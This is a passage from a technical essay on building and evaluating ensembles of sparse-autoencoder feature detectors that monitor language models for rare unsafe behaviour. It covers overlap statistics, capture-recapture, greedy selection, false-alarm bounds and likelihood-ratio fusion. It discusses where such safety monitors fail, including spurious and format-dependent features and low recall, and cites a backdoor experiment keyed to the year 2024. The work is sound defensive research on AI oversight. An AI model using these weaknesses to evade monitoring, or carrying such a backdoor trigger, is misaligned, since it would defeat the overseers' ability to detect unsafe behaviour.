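This test set is too small to show convincingly that the detectors are complementary, because even zero overlap could easily occur by chance. If each detector has 25% recall, the probability of zero overlap by chance first drops below 5% at 36 positives, where each detector catches nine.

If two detectors each catch 25 of 100 positives independently, they share 6.25 hits on average, and between 3 and 10 in about 97% of cases. The chance that they share none is about 1 in 4,600, so a pair chosen in advance that shares no hits is very probably complementary on this kind of data.

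The calculation no longer holds if such a pair was found by searching. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs. Even if the features fired independently with 25 hits each, about 108 pairs would share no hits by chance. Confirming that such a pair is complementary requires positives that were not used in the search.

More test records do not help measure overlap if they are all worded alike, because two detectors may have no overlap on one set of wordings and a good deal on another. Bolik and colleagues tested whether putting an adjective before a noun simply adds features to those already active on the noun, and concluded that SAE features generally do not behave this way. Small changes in wording may therefore change which detectors fire.

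### Capture–recapture

Calculating recall requires the total number of positives, which the operator of a deployed system usually doesn't know. With two detectors, the operator can estimate that number using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group has marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the population.

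In the same way, B's hits serve as a sample of the positives on which to measure A's recall. If A also caught 6 of B's 25 hits, its estimated recall is 24%. Since A caught 25 positives, the estimated total is 25/0.24, or 104. In general:

estimated total positives = (A's hits × B's hits) / shared hits

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If each detector has 25 hits, an overlap of 10 gives an estimate of 63 positives, while an overlap of 3 gives 208. Both overlaps are within the normal range for independent detectors when there are 100 positives. With no shared hits, the formula gives no finite estimate.

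False alarms also distort the estimate. If 5 unshared false alarms remain in each detector's hits, the estimate becomes 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 positives instead of 104. High-precision detectors suit this method because a reviewer has few false alarms to remove.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes the detectors are independent. Suppose A and B catch 25 positives each and share only 2. The formula gives 313 positives, of which the detectors have found 48 and missed 265. But if A catches fraud in English, B catches fraud in Spanish, and the 2 shared records contain both languages, the total might be just 48, with nothing missed. A small overlap can mean either that many positives remain unseen or that the detectors specialise, and we can't tell which from the three counts alone.

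Detectors can also overlap more than they would if they were independent, often because some positives are easier to catch than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 positives are easy and 50 are hard, and that each detector catches 45% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, for an overall recall of 25%. Even if the detectors fire independently within each group, they share about 10 hits instead of 6. Capture–recapture then estimates only 61 positives because it leaves out many of the hard cases that both detectors miss.

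### Two reviewers tested on planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) evaluates AI reviewers on work with a known number of errors, so its counts can test both the independence benchmark and capture–recapture. It uses 30 Korean-language pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude itself, in a new session without the original conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

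In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), and both found 35 of those 85, a Jaccard index of 41.2%. Two separate reviews by Claude together found only 64 errors (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0 points.

The gain might come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from different models complementing each other. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Claude reviews also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the headline result uses the best run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

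The two models overlapped much more than independent reviewers would. They found 56 and 64 of the 150 errors, so if their hits were independent, they would be expected to share 24 and have a combined recall of 64%. They actually shared 35 and had a combined recall of 56.7%, which corresponds to a phi of 0.31. Because of this overlap, capture–recapture estimates a total of only 102 errors (56 × 64 / 35), almost a third below the actual 150.

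Combined recall was below the independence level, and a likely cause is that some errors are harder to catch than others. On average, Claude caught 48% of factual errors but only 13% of errors that involved missing context. GPT-5.4, in a version of the test that also showed it the original request, caught 58% and 26%. Song found the same shortfall within individual pieces of work, so differences in how easy the pieces were to review can't be the only cause.

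The models had different strengths. On code, Claude's reviews had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4's with the same instructions (40.7% against 29.8%), while on tutorials GPT-5.4 led by 40.7% to 24.5%. These differences evidently did not offset the models' shared tendency to catch the easier errors. Adding a third model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised combined recall only to 58.0%, or two more errors. An independent reviewer with Gemini's average recall of 29.3% would have added about 19.

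A smaller test on news fact-checking, using 12 articles with 43 known errors, illustrates why the Jaccard index alone can mislead. Over three reviews each, Claude found 55.8% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 76.7%, and together they found 86.0%.

| | Planted errors | News fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 41.2% | 54.1% |
| Jaccard index under independence | 24.9% | 47.7% |
| Combined recall | 56.7% | 86.0% |
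| Combined recall under independence | 64.1% | 89.7% |
| Phi | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The higher Jaccard index in fact-checking follows mostly from the higher recalls. Song suggests it may mean that some errors are detectable across models, but by the other measures the reviewers were closer to independence than in the main experiment. With only 43 errors, the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

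Neither reviewer was a high-precision detector. In the main experiment, only about 30% of their findings matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real, unplanted errors. Song repeated the comparison on a public set of flawed model responses, where a mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more than two reviews by the same model, a difference well within the margin of error. The study is therefore better evidence that capable detectors tend to miss the same cases than that a second model reliably adds recall.

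### Diversity and ensemble accuracy

Measures such as phi and Yule's Q would be most useful if they could predict how well an ensemble performs. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten such measures, including double-fault, and found that whether the measures predicted performance depended heavily on how the ensembles were built.

The first experiment simulated classifiers that were all about equally accurate and equally dependent on one another. For these classifiers, every measure closely tracked how much a majority vote improved on the best single classifier, with rank correlations of at least 0.94 in absolute value (1 would mean a perfect match in ranking).

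The link between diversity and majority-vote accuracy weakened when pairs of classifiers within an ensemble could differ in diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker examined all 563 possible ways three classifiers can each be right on 18 of 30 cases. The rank correlation with majority-vote accuracy fell to about 0.5 in absolute value for nine of the ten diversity measures. One ensemble had a negative average phi, which suggests useful diversity, but its majority vote was right on only 17 cases, one fewer than each classifier alone.

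The measures did even worse on real data. For 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers trained on breast cancer data, the correlation between Yule's Q and the improvement from majority voting was −0.17, and the best measure reached 0.38. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value in that experiment. In further tests on speech sounds and artificial data, average correlations between diversity and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30.

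Double-fault was sometimes an exception, with a correlation of −0.95 in one of those tests. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers and likewise found reasonable correlations for only two measures, one of them double-fault. This did not surprise them, since both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

These results concern accuracy, mostly under majority voting, which works poorly for low-recall detectors. How much diversity helps depends on the rule for combining detectors. If three detectors each catch 25 of 100 positives, with no overlap, an ensemble that flags a record when any of them fires has 75% recall. A majority vote has 0% recall, because no two detectors fire on the same positive.

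Low overlap also helps only if the extra alarms are correct. A detector that fires on a random quarter of all records is independent of every other detector. If it were added to a detector that catches 25 of 100 positives, it would catch about 19 more, but it would also raise about 2,475 false alarms on 9,900 negatives. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) split an ensemble's expected error into bias, variance and diversity for many ways of scoring errors. They argue that designers should trade these off instead of maximising diversity.

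With three or more detectors, the overlaps between pairs do not determine the combined recall. If three detectors each catch 25 of 100 positives and every pair shares 6, they catch 63 together when all three share the same 6, but only 57 when no positive triggers all three. Counting the positives that a new detector catches and the existing ensemble misses shows how much the detector adds.

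## Choosing the detectors and estimating their error rates

An SAE can supply thousands of candidate detectors, far too many to try every combination. Greedy selection builds the ensemble one detector at a time instead:

1. Split the labelled records into a selection set and a test set, and put the test set aside.
2. Count each candidate's correct and false alarms on the selection set.
3. Discard candidates with precision below a chosen floor, such as 95%, and candidates with too few alarms to judge.
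4. Start with the candidate that catches the most positives, then keep adding the one that catches the most positives the ensemble still misses (the highest marginal recall).
5. Stop when the best remaining gain is within the noise.
6. Run the finished ensemble once on the test set, as if it were a single detector that fires whenever any member fires.

*Learning Rules-First Classifiers* (Cohen, Daniely and colleagues, 2018) describes a closely related procedure. Its algorithm considers only features that never fire on a negative in the training data, and adds one if it covers enough examples that the earlier features missed. An ordinary linear classifier handles the records on which no chosen feature fires. In a test on artificial data with 20 truly perfect features, accuracy rose as the limit on the number of features increased to 20, and fell as the limit increased further.

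### How close greedy selection comes to the best ensemble

Greedy selection can miss the best combination. Suppose an ensemble has room for two detectors. Detectors D and E catch 25 positives each, with no overlap. Detector C catches 26, of which D also catches 13 and E catches the other 13. Greedy selection picks C first, and adding either D or E then catches only 12 more, for a total of 38. D and E together catch 50.

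Choosing the best ensemble of a given size is the maximum coverage problem, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But greedy selection always catches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the positives that the best ensemble of the same size would catch. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which uses greedy selection to measure how many distinct arguments a debate could cover, credits this result to Nemhauser and colleagues.

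The proof is short. Suppose the best ensemble has *k* detectors and catches M positives. If greedy selection has caught fewer than M so far, the best ensemble's detectors together catch at least the difference in new positives, so one of them alone catches at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* steps, the gap is at most

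(1 − 1/k)^k × M

For two detectors this is 25% of M, so the 38 out of 50 above (76%) is almost the worst possible result. As *k* grows, the figure rises towards 1/e, or 37%.

According to *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025), no other fast method has a higher known guarantee than greedy selection. In practice, greedy selection often does much better than its guarantee. *On the Average-Case Performance of Greedy for Maximum Coverage* (2026) cites earlier work on real data in which greedy selection of 50 or more sets always reached at least 95% of the best possible coverage.

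The guarantee covers only positives in the selection set, not new records, and it doesn't limit false alarms. The precision floor in step 3 only partly makes up for this. Suppose 38 of a candidate's 40 alarms are correct, so it passes a 95% floor. If the ensemble already catches 36 of those 38 positives, the candidate adds two positives and up to two false alarms, so its new alarms may be only 50% precise. It is therefore worth applying a precision floor to the new alarms as well.

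We can also penalise overlap directly, as *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) does when choosing classification rules, but the guarantee then drops to a quarter of the best achievable score. An ensemble also mostly doesn't need the penalty, because greedy selection already gives no credit for positives that another member catches.

The gain in step 5 is biased upwards because each new detector is the best of many on the selection set. A separate validation set gives a less biased but imprecise estimate. If, out of 200 validation positives, a new detector catches 4 that the existing ensemble misses, its marginal recall is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%. Since adding a detector can never lower the ensemble's recall, the operator has to decide in advance what gain would justify the extra false alarms, and stop adding detectors when the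 lower end of the interval falls below that gain.

### Scores for ranking candidates

Many methods simply rank features by an individual score and keep the top few. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do this to monitor responses while a model is still writing them. They take each feature's highest activation in a record and compute

score = (mean on unsafe records − mean on safe records) / (standard deviation on unsafe records + standard deviation on safe records)

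They typically keep the 32 highest-scoring features, add up their activations at each token, weighted by score, and stop the response if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Fang and colleagues also tried ranking features by F1, by correlation with the safety label, and by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. They report "highly consistent" rankings but give no figures. Even if the rankings are consistent, the top-ranked detectors may be the wrong kind for rare behaviour. The table compares two hypothetical detectors on a selection set in which half the examples are positive.

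| | P: 25% recall, no false positives | Q: 80% recall, 30% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised difference (the formula above) | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.27% |

Q ranks first on all four scores, even though nearly all its alarms would be false at a realistic base rate. A minimum precision requirement would exclude it.

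Ranking features one by one also ignores overlap, so the top 32 could include several features that fire on the same records. NExT-Guard still averaged an F1 of 90.8 on three sets of prompts, compared with 84.4 for the best other system that monitors text as it appears. On three sets of responses, it averaged 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best rival. Nearly all of the gain on responses came from one dataset, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and that rival scored 63.7. NExT-Guard scored 81.2 to the rival's 84.6 on the second dataset and 82.9 to 82.7 on the third. F1 on these benchmarks doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise on ordinary traffic.

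### Features that look precise by chance

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features unrelated to the unsafe behaviour, and each fires on five records of a selection set that is half positives. The chance that all five are positives is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so about 512 useless features will have 100% precision on that set by chance.

Greedy selection makes this worse by choosing features that catch different positives. If the set has 500 positives and 500 negatives, greedy selection could easily find 20 of these features that don't overlap. The ensemble would appear to have 20% recall and 100% precision. On new records it would fire on about 10% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, so its precision would be 50%.

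Requiring more alarms per candidate quickly removes such features:

| Alarms per feature | Useless features expected to look perfect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 512 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 14 | 1 |
| 19 | 0.03 |

A lower precision floor lets more features pass by chance. If each feature fired on 20 records and the floor were 90%, about three would pass this way.

More negatives also help, and they are usually easy to collect because most ordinary traffic is negative. In a set of 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, if each of the 16,384 features raised two alarms at random, only one or two features would look perfect by chance. With three alarms each, almost certainly none would.

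Cohen and colleagues met the same problem when they classified tweets as positive or negative by their words. They used 3,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 8,000 for testing, with about 6,500 word stems as candidate features. No stem was a perfect predictor, so they required a precision of at least 75% for one sentiment and 90% for the other, and required each stem to appear in a minimum number of tweets. Admitting more candidates improved accuracy at first, but then reduced it as uninformative stems were accepted as rules.

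A more formal approach limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features. Each copy is correlated with the other features in the same way as the original but has no link of its own to the label. The method selects a feature only if a classifier gives it clearly more weight than its copy. With a limit of 10%, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 features for the sentiment of film reviews, so about 13 of them could be false discoveries.

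The method is a poor fit for rare, precise detectors. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which could exclude a feature that fires on just a few unsafe records. The method also builds its copies as if activations roughly followed a bell curve, but most SAE features are exactly zero on most inputs. A selected feature helps predict the label, but its alarms may still be imprecise.

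The simplest safeguard is fresh data. If the 512 lucky features each fired on 5 records of a second balanced set, about 16 would look perfect again, and after a third set probably one or none would be left. This safeguard fails if the operator keeps using the same test set to pick a better ensemble, because the test set then becomes selection data.

### Features that depend on the test format

Testing on fresh data won't reveal that a feature responds to an irrelevant property of the positives if the new positives share that property. In Kumar's backdoor experiment, every positive contained the year 2024 and no negative did. A feature that fired on any mention of 2024 would have made no errors on any number of such records, but it would raise false alarms on ordinary text that mentions the year.

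In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for such artefacts among SAE features that predict when Google's Gemma 3 models answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They presented each question in three formats and with the answers in different orders. They then measured how much each feature's activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the answers, and the topic or length of the text. A feature's risk score was its highest percentile rank across these four measures, and features with a score above 0.80 failed.

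The researchers applied this test to their adaptation of HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting hallucinations. Of the 711 features its classifiers used, 679 (95.5%) failed in every setting where a classifier used them, and only nine passed in every setting.

The result is less extreme than it sounds because the score is relative. If the four rankings were independent, a randomly chosen feature would have a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance of failing in any one setting. The HalluSAE features also fired unusually often, on a median of 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.13% for the features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected. The failure rate for rare, precise features might be quite different.

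A second comparison suggests that HalluSAE's selection step added little. Its classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on test questions, while classifiers built on randomly chosen active features reached 0.761. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the selected features have any special connection to the errors.

The best protection is to vary the irrelevant properties on purpose. For the backdoor, this would mean adding negatives that mention 2024 in other contexts. All versions of a question should also go into the same part of the data, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues arranged. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of the selection records.

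Even a feature that passes all these tests may not cause the behaviour it predicts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that correlations and similar scores generally can't be used to predict the effect of changing a feature. When they set single features to zero, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of the effect right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for a method that uses the model's gradients. An ensemble doesn't need causal features to detect unsafe behaviour, but these scores are a poor way to choose features to switch off if an operator wants to prevent it.

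### How little zero false alarms can prove

Once the ensemble is fixed, the test set gives an estimate of its false-positive rate. A rate of zero on the test set does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms on *n* independent negatives is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the false-positive rate ≈ 3 / number of negatives tested

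With no false alarms on 300 negatives, the upper bound is about 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 25%, a false-positive rate of 1% gives a precision of

(0.001 × 0.25) / (0.001 × 0.25 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 2.4%

A detector with a perfect test result could therefore raise about 40 false alarms for every true one. The table shows how many negatives the test needs to rule this out, assuming the same base rate and recall.

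| Negatives tested, no false alarms | Upper bound on false-positive rate | Precision at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 71% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 96% |

Kumar's test had 2,000 negatives, so even a perfect result guarantees a precision of only 14% at this base rate. The actual guarantee is weaker, because the rule of three applies only to a detector fixed in advance, and Kumar chose the feature using the same records. The rule also requires the negatives to be a random sample of the traffic the detector will run on. Three hundred variations on ten prompts provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated prompts.

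Testing the ensemble as a whole can give a tighter bound on its false-alarm rate than adding the detectors' separate bounds. If ten detectors each raise no false alarms on the same 300 negatives, the rule of three gives each a bound of 1%, and these add up to 10%. But the ensemble also raised no false alarms on those negatives, so its own bound is 1%.

An upper bound is a cautious figure, and later calculations need a best estimate that isn't zero. The usual Bayesian choice is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate using two numbers, α and β. They work like counts of alarms and silences seen before the test. After the test, the distribution becomes

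Beta(α + alarms, β + silences), with mean (α + alarms) / (α + β + records tested)

Setting α = β = 1 treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. If a detector then raises no false alarms on 300 negatives, the result is Beta(1, 301), with a mean of 0.33% and a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, almost the same as the rule of three gives. With so few alarms, the choice of α and β matters. Another common choice, α = β = 0.5, gives a mean of 0.17% and an upper bound of about 0.64%.

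The same formula works for recall and precision. If a detector catches 25 of 100 positives, the distribution for its recall is Beta(26, 76), with a mean of 25.5% and a 95% interval of about 18% to 34%.

With very little data, the interval can cover most of the range from 0% to 100%. Lambros and Wilson's *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* used three language models to sort 6,639 reports of AI security incidents and harms into 20 risk categories. For one category, it had only a single human check of the models' precision. With a prior of α = β = 1, that check gave an estimate of 33% and a 90% interval from 3% to 78%.

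### Finding the positives that no detector caught

In deployment, an operator can measure precision directly by reviewing alarms. If 25 of 26 alarms turn out to be correct, the precision distribution is Beta(26, 2), with a 95% interval of about 81% to 99%. This estimate already reflects the real base rate, so the operator doesn't need to know it.

Reviewing alarms lets us estimate precision but not recall, because the missed positives are among the records on which no detector fired. With 25 correct alarms, recall is 100% if there are no other positives and 25% if there are 75 more. Capture–recapture estimates recall from the overlap between detectors, but it assumes that they fire independently.

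Labelling a random sample of the silent records avoids that assumption, and OpenAI does something similar with unflagged traffic. The calculation is

estimated missed positives = number of silent records × share of positives in the sample

estimated recall = positives caught / (positives caught + estimated missed positives)

Suppose an ensemble correctly flags 25 positives and leaves 9,974 records unflagged. If reviewers label 500 of the unflagged records at random and find 4 positives, the estimate is 80 missed positives and a recall of 24%, with a 95% interval for recall of about 11% to 53%. If they label 2,000 and find 15 positives, the interval narrows to about 17% to 37%. Even if they found no positives in 500, recall could be as low as 29%, because by the rule of three up to 0.6% of the unflagged records, or about 60, could still be positives.

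This takes many more labels when the behaviour is rarer. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a recall of 25%, only about 1 in 1,300 silent records is a positive. A sample of 500 would then contain no positives about 69% of the time, and finding 15 would take about 20,000 labels.

Reviewers can save some of this work by sampling more heavily where missed positives are likely. Suppose a broader, less precise detector flags 1,000 of the 9,974 silent records, including 60 of the 75 missed positives. If reviewers label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged records and scale up each group separately, the standard error of the estimated number of missed positives falls from about 38 to about 26. They still have to sample the unflagged group, because otherwise they would never find the positives that the broader detector also misses.

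Labelling mistakes matter more here than in reviewing alarms, because nearly all silent records are negatives. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.5% of negatives as positives, a sample of 500 would contain two or three mislabelled negatives alongside about four real positives. The estimated recall would fall from 25% to about 17%. A second review of every apparent positive would remove most of these errors. Reviewers should also judge each record before they see the detectors' output. The reviewer in the incident study did this for 1,200 reports, including some on which the three models agreed and some on which they disagreed.

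An ensemble's recall can be used to correct its total count of positives, but not its count of a type of behaviour that none of its detectors ever catches. Lambros and Wilson had this problem with reports that belonged to none of their 20 categories. These reports made up about 38% of the human-labelled set, but their main classifier recognised none of them because it always assigned a category. No correction based on the classifier's own counts could recover them, although another language model recognised about half of them on the same set.

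## What one or several alarms say about a record

An operator who has chosen the detectors and estimated their error rates still needs a rule for combining their outputs into one answer. The two simplest are the union, which fires if any detector fires, and the intersection, which fires only if all of them do.

### Union and intersection

A union misses a positive only if every detector misses it. If the detectors fire independently on positives, with recalls r₁ to rₙ, then

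union recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

intersection recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Putting false-positive rates in place of recalls gives the false-positive rate of each rule, provided that the false alarms are independent too.

Suppose four detectors like A each have 25% recall on 100 positives and raise one false alarm on 9,900 negatives. If they detect positives independently, all four miss 0.75⁴ = 31.6% of them, so the union has 68.4% recall. False alarms this rare almost never coincide, so the union raises about four, and its precision is 68.4/72.4 = 94.5%. The intersection raises practically no false alarms but catches only 0.4% of the positives. If the detectors instead have no detected positives in common, the union catches all 100 with four false alarms, for a precision of 96.2%, and the intersection catches none.

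For two detectors that are not independent, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, on tests for a disease of sheep, gives a correction:

union recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) − covariance

The covariance is the share of positives that both detectors catch, minus the share expected under independence.

In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities to derive limits that hold regardless of how a union's members depend on one another. A union's recall is at least the highest recall among its members and at most the sum of their recalls. The same limits apply to its false-positive rate. For the four detectors, recall therefore lies between 25% and 100%, with one to four false alarms, and precision lies between 25/29 = 86.2% and 100/101 = 99.0%.

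Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* that a union works best when the detectors catch different positives but raise their false alarms on the same negatives. An intersection works best when they catch the same positives but raise false alarms on different negatives.

An operator can also run the detectors one after another and stop as soon as the result is certain, which reduces the number of runs without changing the alarms. For an intersection, the operator can stop at the first detector that doesn't alarm, so if A runs first, only 26 of the 10,000 records need a second detector. Nearly every record needs all four detectors for a union, because the operator can stop early only after an alarm.

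### Multiplying likelihood ratios

A union treats a record with one alarm the same as a record with four. Giving each record its own probability is easiest with odds, the number of positives for every negative. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1/99 before any detector runs.

An alarm from A multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio of 2,475. A silence has a likelihood ratio too:

(1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.75 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.75

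Under conditional independence, the probability of a whole pattern of alarms and silences in a positive is the product of the separate probabilities, and the same is true in a negative. Dividing one product by the other gives the product of the likelihood ratios, so

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of detector 1 × likelihood ratio of detector 2 × …

One alarm and three silences give odds of (1/99) × 2,475 × 0.75³ = 10.5, or a probability of about 91%. Counting records gives the same result.

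| Alarms on the record | Positives (of 100) | Negatives (of 9,900) | Probability of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 9,896 | 0.32% |
| One | 42.2 | 4 | 91.3% |
| Two or more | 26.2 | 0.0006 | over 99.99% |

When A was the only detector running, a record it flagged had a 96.2% probability of being positive. The probability is lower now that the other three are running and silent, because a positive would often have set off at least one of them. The union's precision of 94.5% averages records with one alarm and records with several, which are nearly certain to be positive. Requiring two alarms would remove the four false alarms but would also lose 42 of the 68 positives.

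A single alarm is weaker evidence in a larger ensemble. With 13 independent detectors of this kind, if one raises an alarm and the other 12 do not, the probability that the alarm is correct is only 44%.

Engineers use the same calculation, called the Chair–Varshney rule, to combine reports from sensors. They take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. In the example, each alarm adds 7.81 to the log odds and each silence subtracts 0.29, so one alarm outweighs 27 silences. More reliable sensors get larger weights, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains.

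According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the rule is optimal among those that use only the detectors' yes-or-no outputs, if the detectors are fixed and conditionally independent and their error rates are known. An SAE feature just above its threshold therefore counts the same as one at ten times the threshold, even if the stronger activation is much better evidence.

The error rates of a very precise detector are also hard to estimate. A's likelihood ratio of 2,475 depends on a single false alarm. Even if its recall is exactly 25%, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate allows likelihood ratios from about 440 to 98,000. At a ratio of 440, one alarm and three silences would give a probability of 65% instead of 91%.

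### When detectors are not independent

If one detector's output changes what to expect from another, the second ratio has to take the first output into account:

ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B given A's output

In the earlier example with easy and hard positives, each detector catches 45% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half. B catches 25% of all positives, but 41% of those A catches and 20% of those A misses. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medical tests. When two tests are positively dependent, the second is more sensitive after a positive first result and less sensitive after a negative one.

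The table compares different ways the hits of four detectors can be related. The first three rows assume the detectors raise four separate false alarms, while identical detectors share one.

| Hits on positives | Union recall | Union precision | Probability after one alarm and three silences | Probability after four silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 100% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0% |
| Independent | 68.4% | 94.5% | 91.3% | 0.32% |
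| More common on easy cases | 54.7% | 93.2% | 85.5% | 0.46% |
| Identical | 25% | 96.2% | never occurs | 0.75% |

If four detectors catch disjoint sets of positives and only detector A fires, the lack of alarms from the other three doesn't count against A's alarm. The other three never fire on a positive that A catches and almost never fire on a negative, so we would expect no alarm from them in either case.

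Two alarms on one record would then point to a false alarm, but only if no positive at all sets off both detectors. If false alarms are independent, the expected number of negatives that set off both A and B is 0.0001, so a double alarm would be as likely true as false if only one positive in a million set off both. A test on 100 positives can't rule this out, because by the rule of three, finding no shared hits still allows an overlap of up to 3%. Treating double alarms as false is therefore safe only if the detectors' definitions make it impossible for a positive to set off both, or if some negatives are known to set off both for a common reason. If one negative in 9,900 did so, a double alarm would be more likely true than false only if more than 1% of positives set off both.

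Identical detectors cause the opposite error. Four copies of A always fire together, so four alarms are no more evidence than one, and the probability is still 96.2%. Multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 379 billion to one. It would also make the probability after no alarms too low, at 0.32% instead of 0.75%. Few operators would include exact copies, but features from neighbouring layers of a model could be nearly identical. One remedy is to treat a group of near-copies as a single detector that fires if any of them fires, and to multiply only the ratios of different groups.

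*Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* recommends testing for independence before relying on it. A simple check is to count how many labelled positives set off exactly one detector. Out of 100 positives, the expected count is about 42 under independence, but about 24 in the example with easy and hard cases.

Bayesian model averaging over single detectors handles the same pattern quite differently, because it averages the detectors' separate probabilities instead of multiplying their evidence.

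### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is another way to combine alarms. It began as a model of several causes that can each produce the same effect, and *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) traces it back to work by Good in 1961. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) states its two conditions: each cause has some probability of being enough to produce the effect, and that probability doesn't depend on which other causes are present. A further term, often called the leak, covers causes that the model leaves out:

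probability of the effect = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The product includes only the causes that are present. We can treat each alarm in an ensemble as a cause and its precision as *p*. Without the leak term, one alarm gives a probability of 96.2%, and two give 1 − (1/26)² = 99.85%. With two alarms and two silences, multiplying likelihood ratios gives 99.997%, so the chance of error is 0.003% rather than 0.15%.

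Multiplying ratios treats both alarms as evidence of the same thing, whereas noisy-OR suits detectors that look for separate behaviours that occur independently, such as fraud and malware. Under noisy-OR, the record is safe only if both alarms are false, which has probability 1/26 × 1/26. Silent detectors don't enter the formula, which is reasonable if each detector catches nearly all cases of its own behaviour. Otherwise, the leak has to cover the missed cases. Like multiplying ratios, noisy-OR counts copies of a detector twice, but the error is much smaller.

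We can also use noisy-OR in the other direction, with unsafe behaviours as the causes and alarms as the effects. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) does this for medicine, where diseases cause findings. For a detector, the leak is its false-positive rate. If ten behaviours can set off a detector, the model needs 11 numbers for it, while a full table would need one for each of the 1,024 combinations of behaviours.

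This version also allows what *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) calls explaining away. Suppose fraud and malware can set off the same detector. An alarm makes both more probable, but if a reviewer then finds fraud, malware becomes less probable again because the fraud already accounts for the alarm.

### Ranking records by likelihood ratio

If reviewers can check only some of the records, the best choice is to start with those that have the highest likelihood ratios. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that flagging these records gives the highest recall of any rule with the same false-positive rate, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

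Flagging every record with a given pattern of alarms adds some recall and some false positives, and the pattern's likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of false-positive rate. At a fixed false-positive rate, a rule that skips a pattern with a high ratio and flags one with a lower ratio instead therefore catches fewer positives.

The base rate multiplies every record's odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it does affect how far down the ranking to go. The Chair–Varshney rule sets that cutoff from the base rate and the severity of each type of error. If these are unknown, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) suggests the Neyman–Pearson approach, which maximises recall under a fixed limit on the false-positive rate.

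That limit may fall partway through a group of records with the same pattern. A rule could then flag a random share of the group, but Fanshawe and colleagues point out that two people with identical test results might receive different diagnoses.

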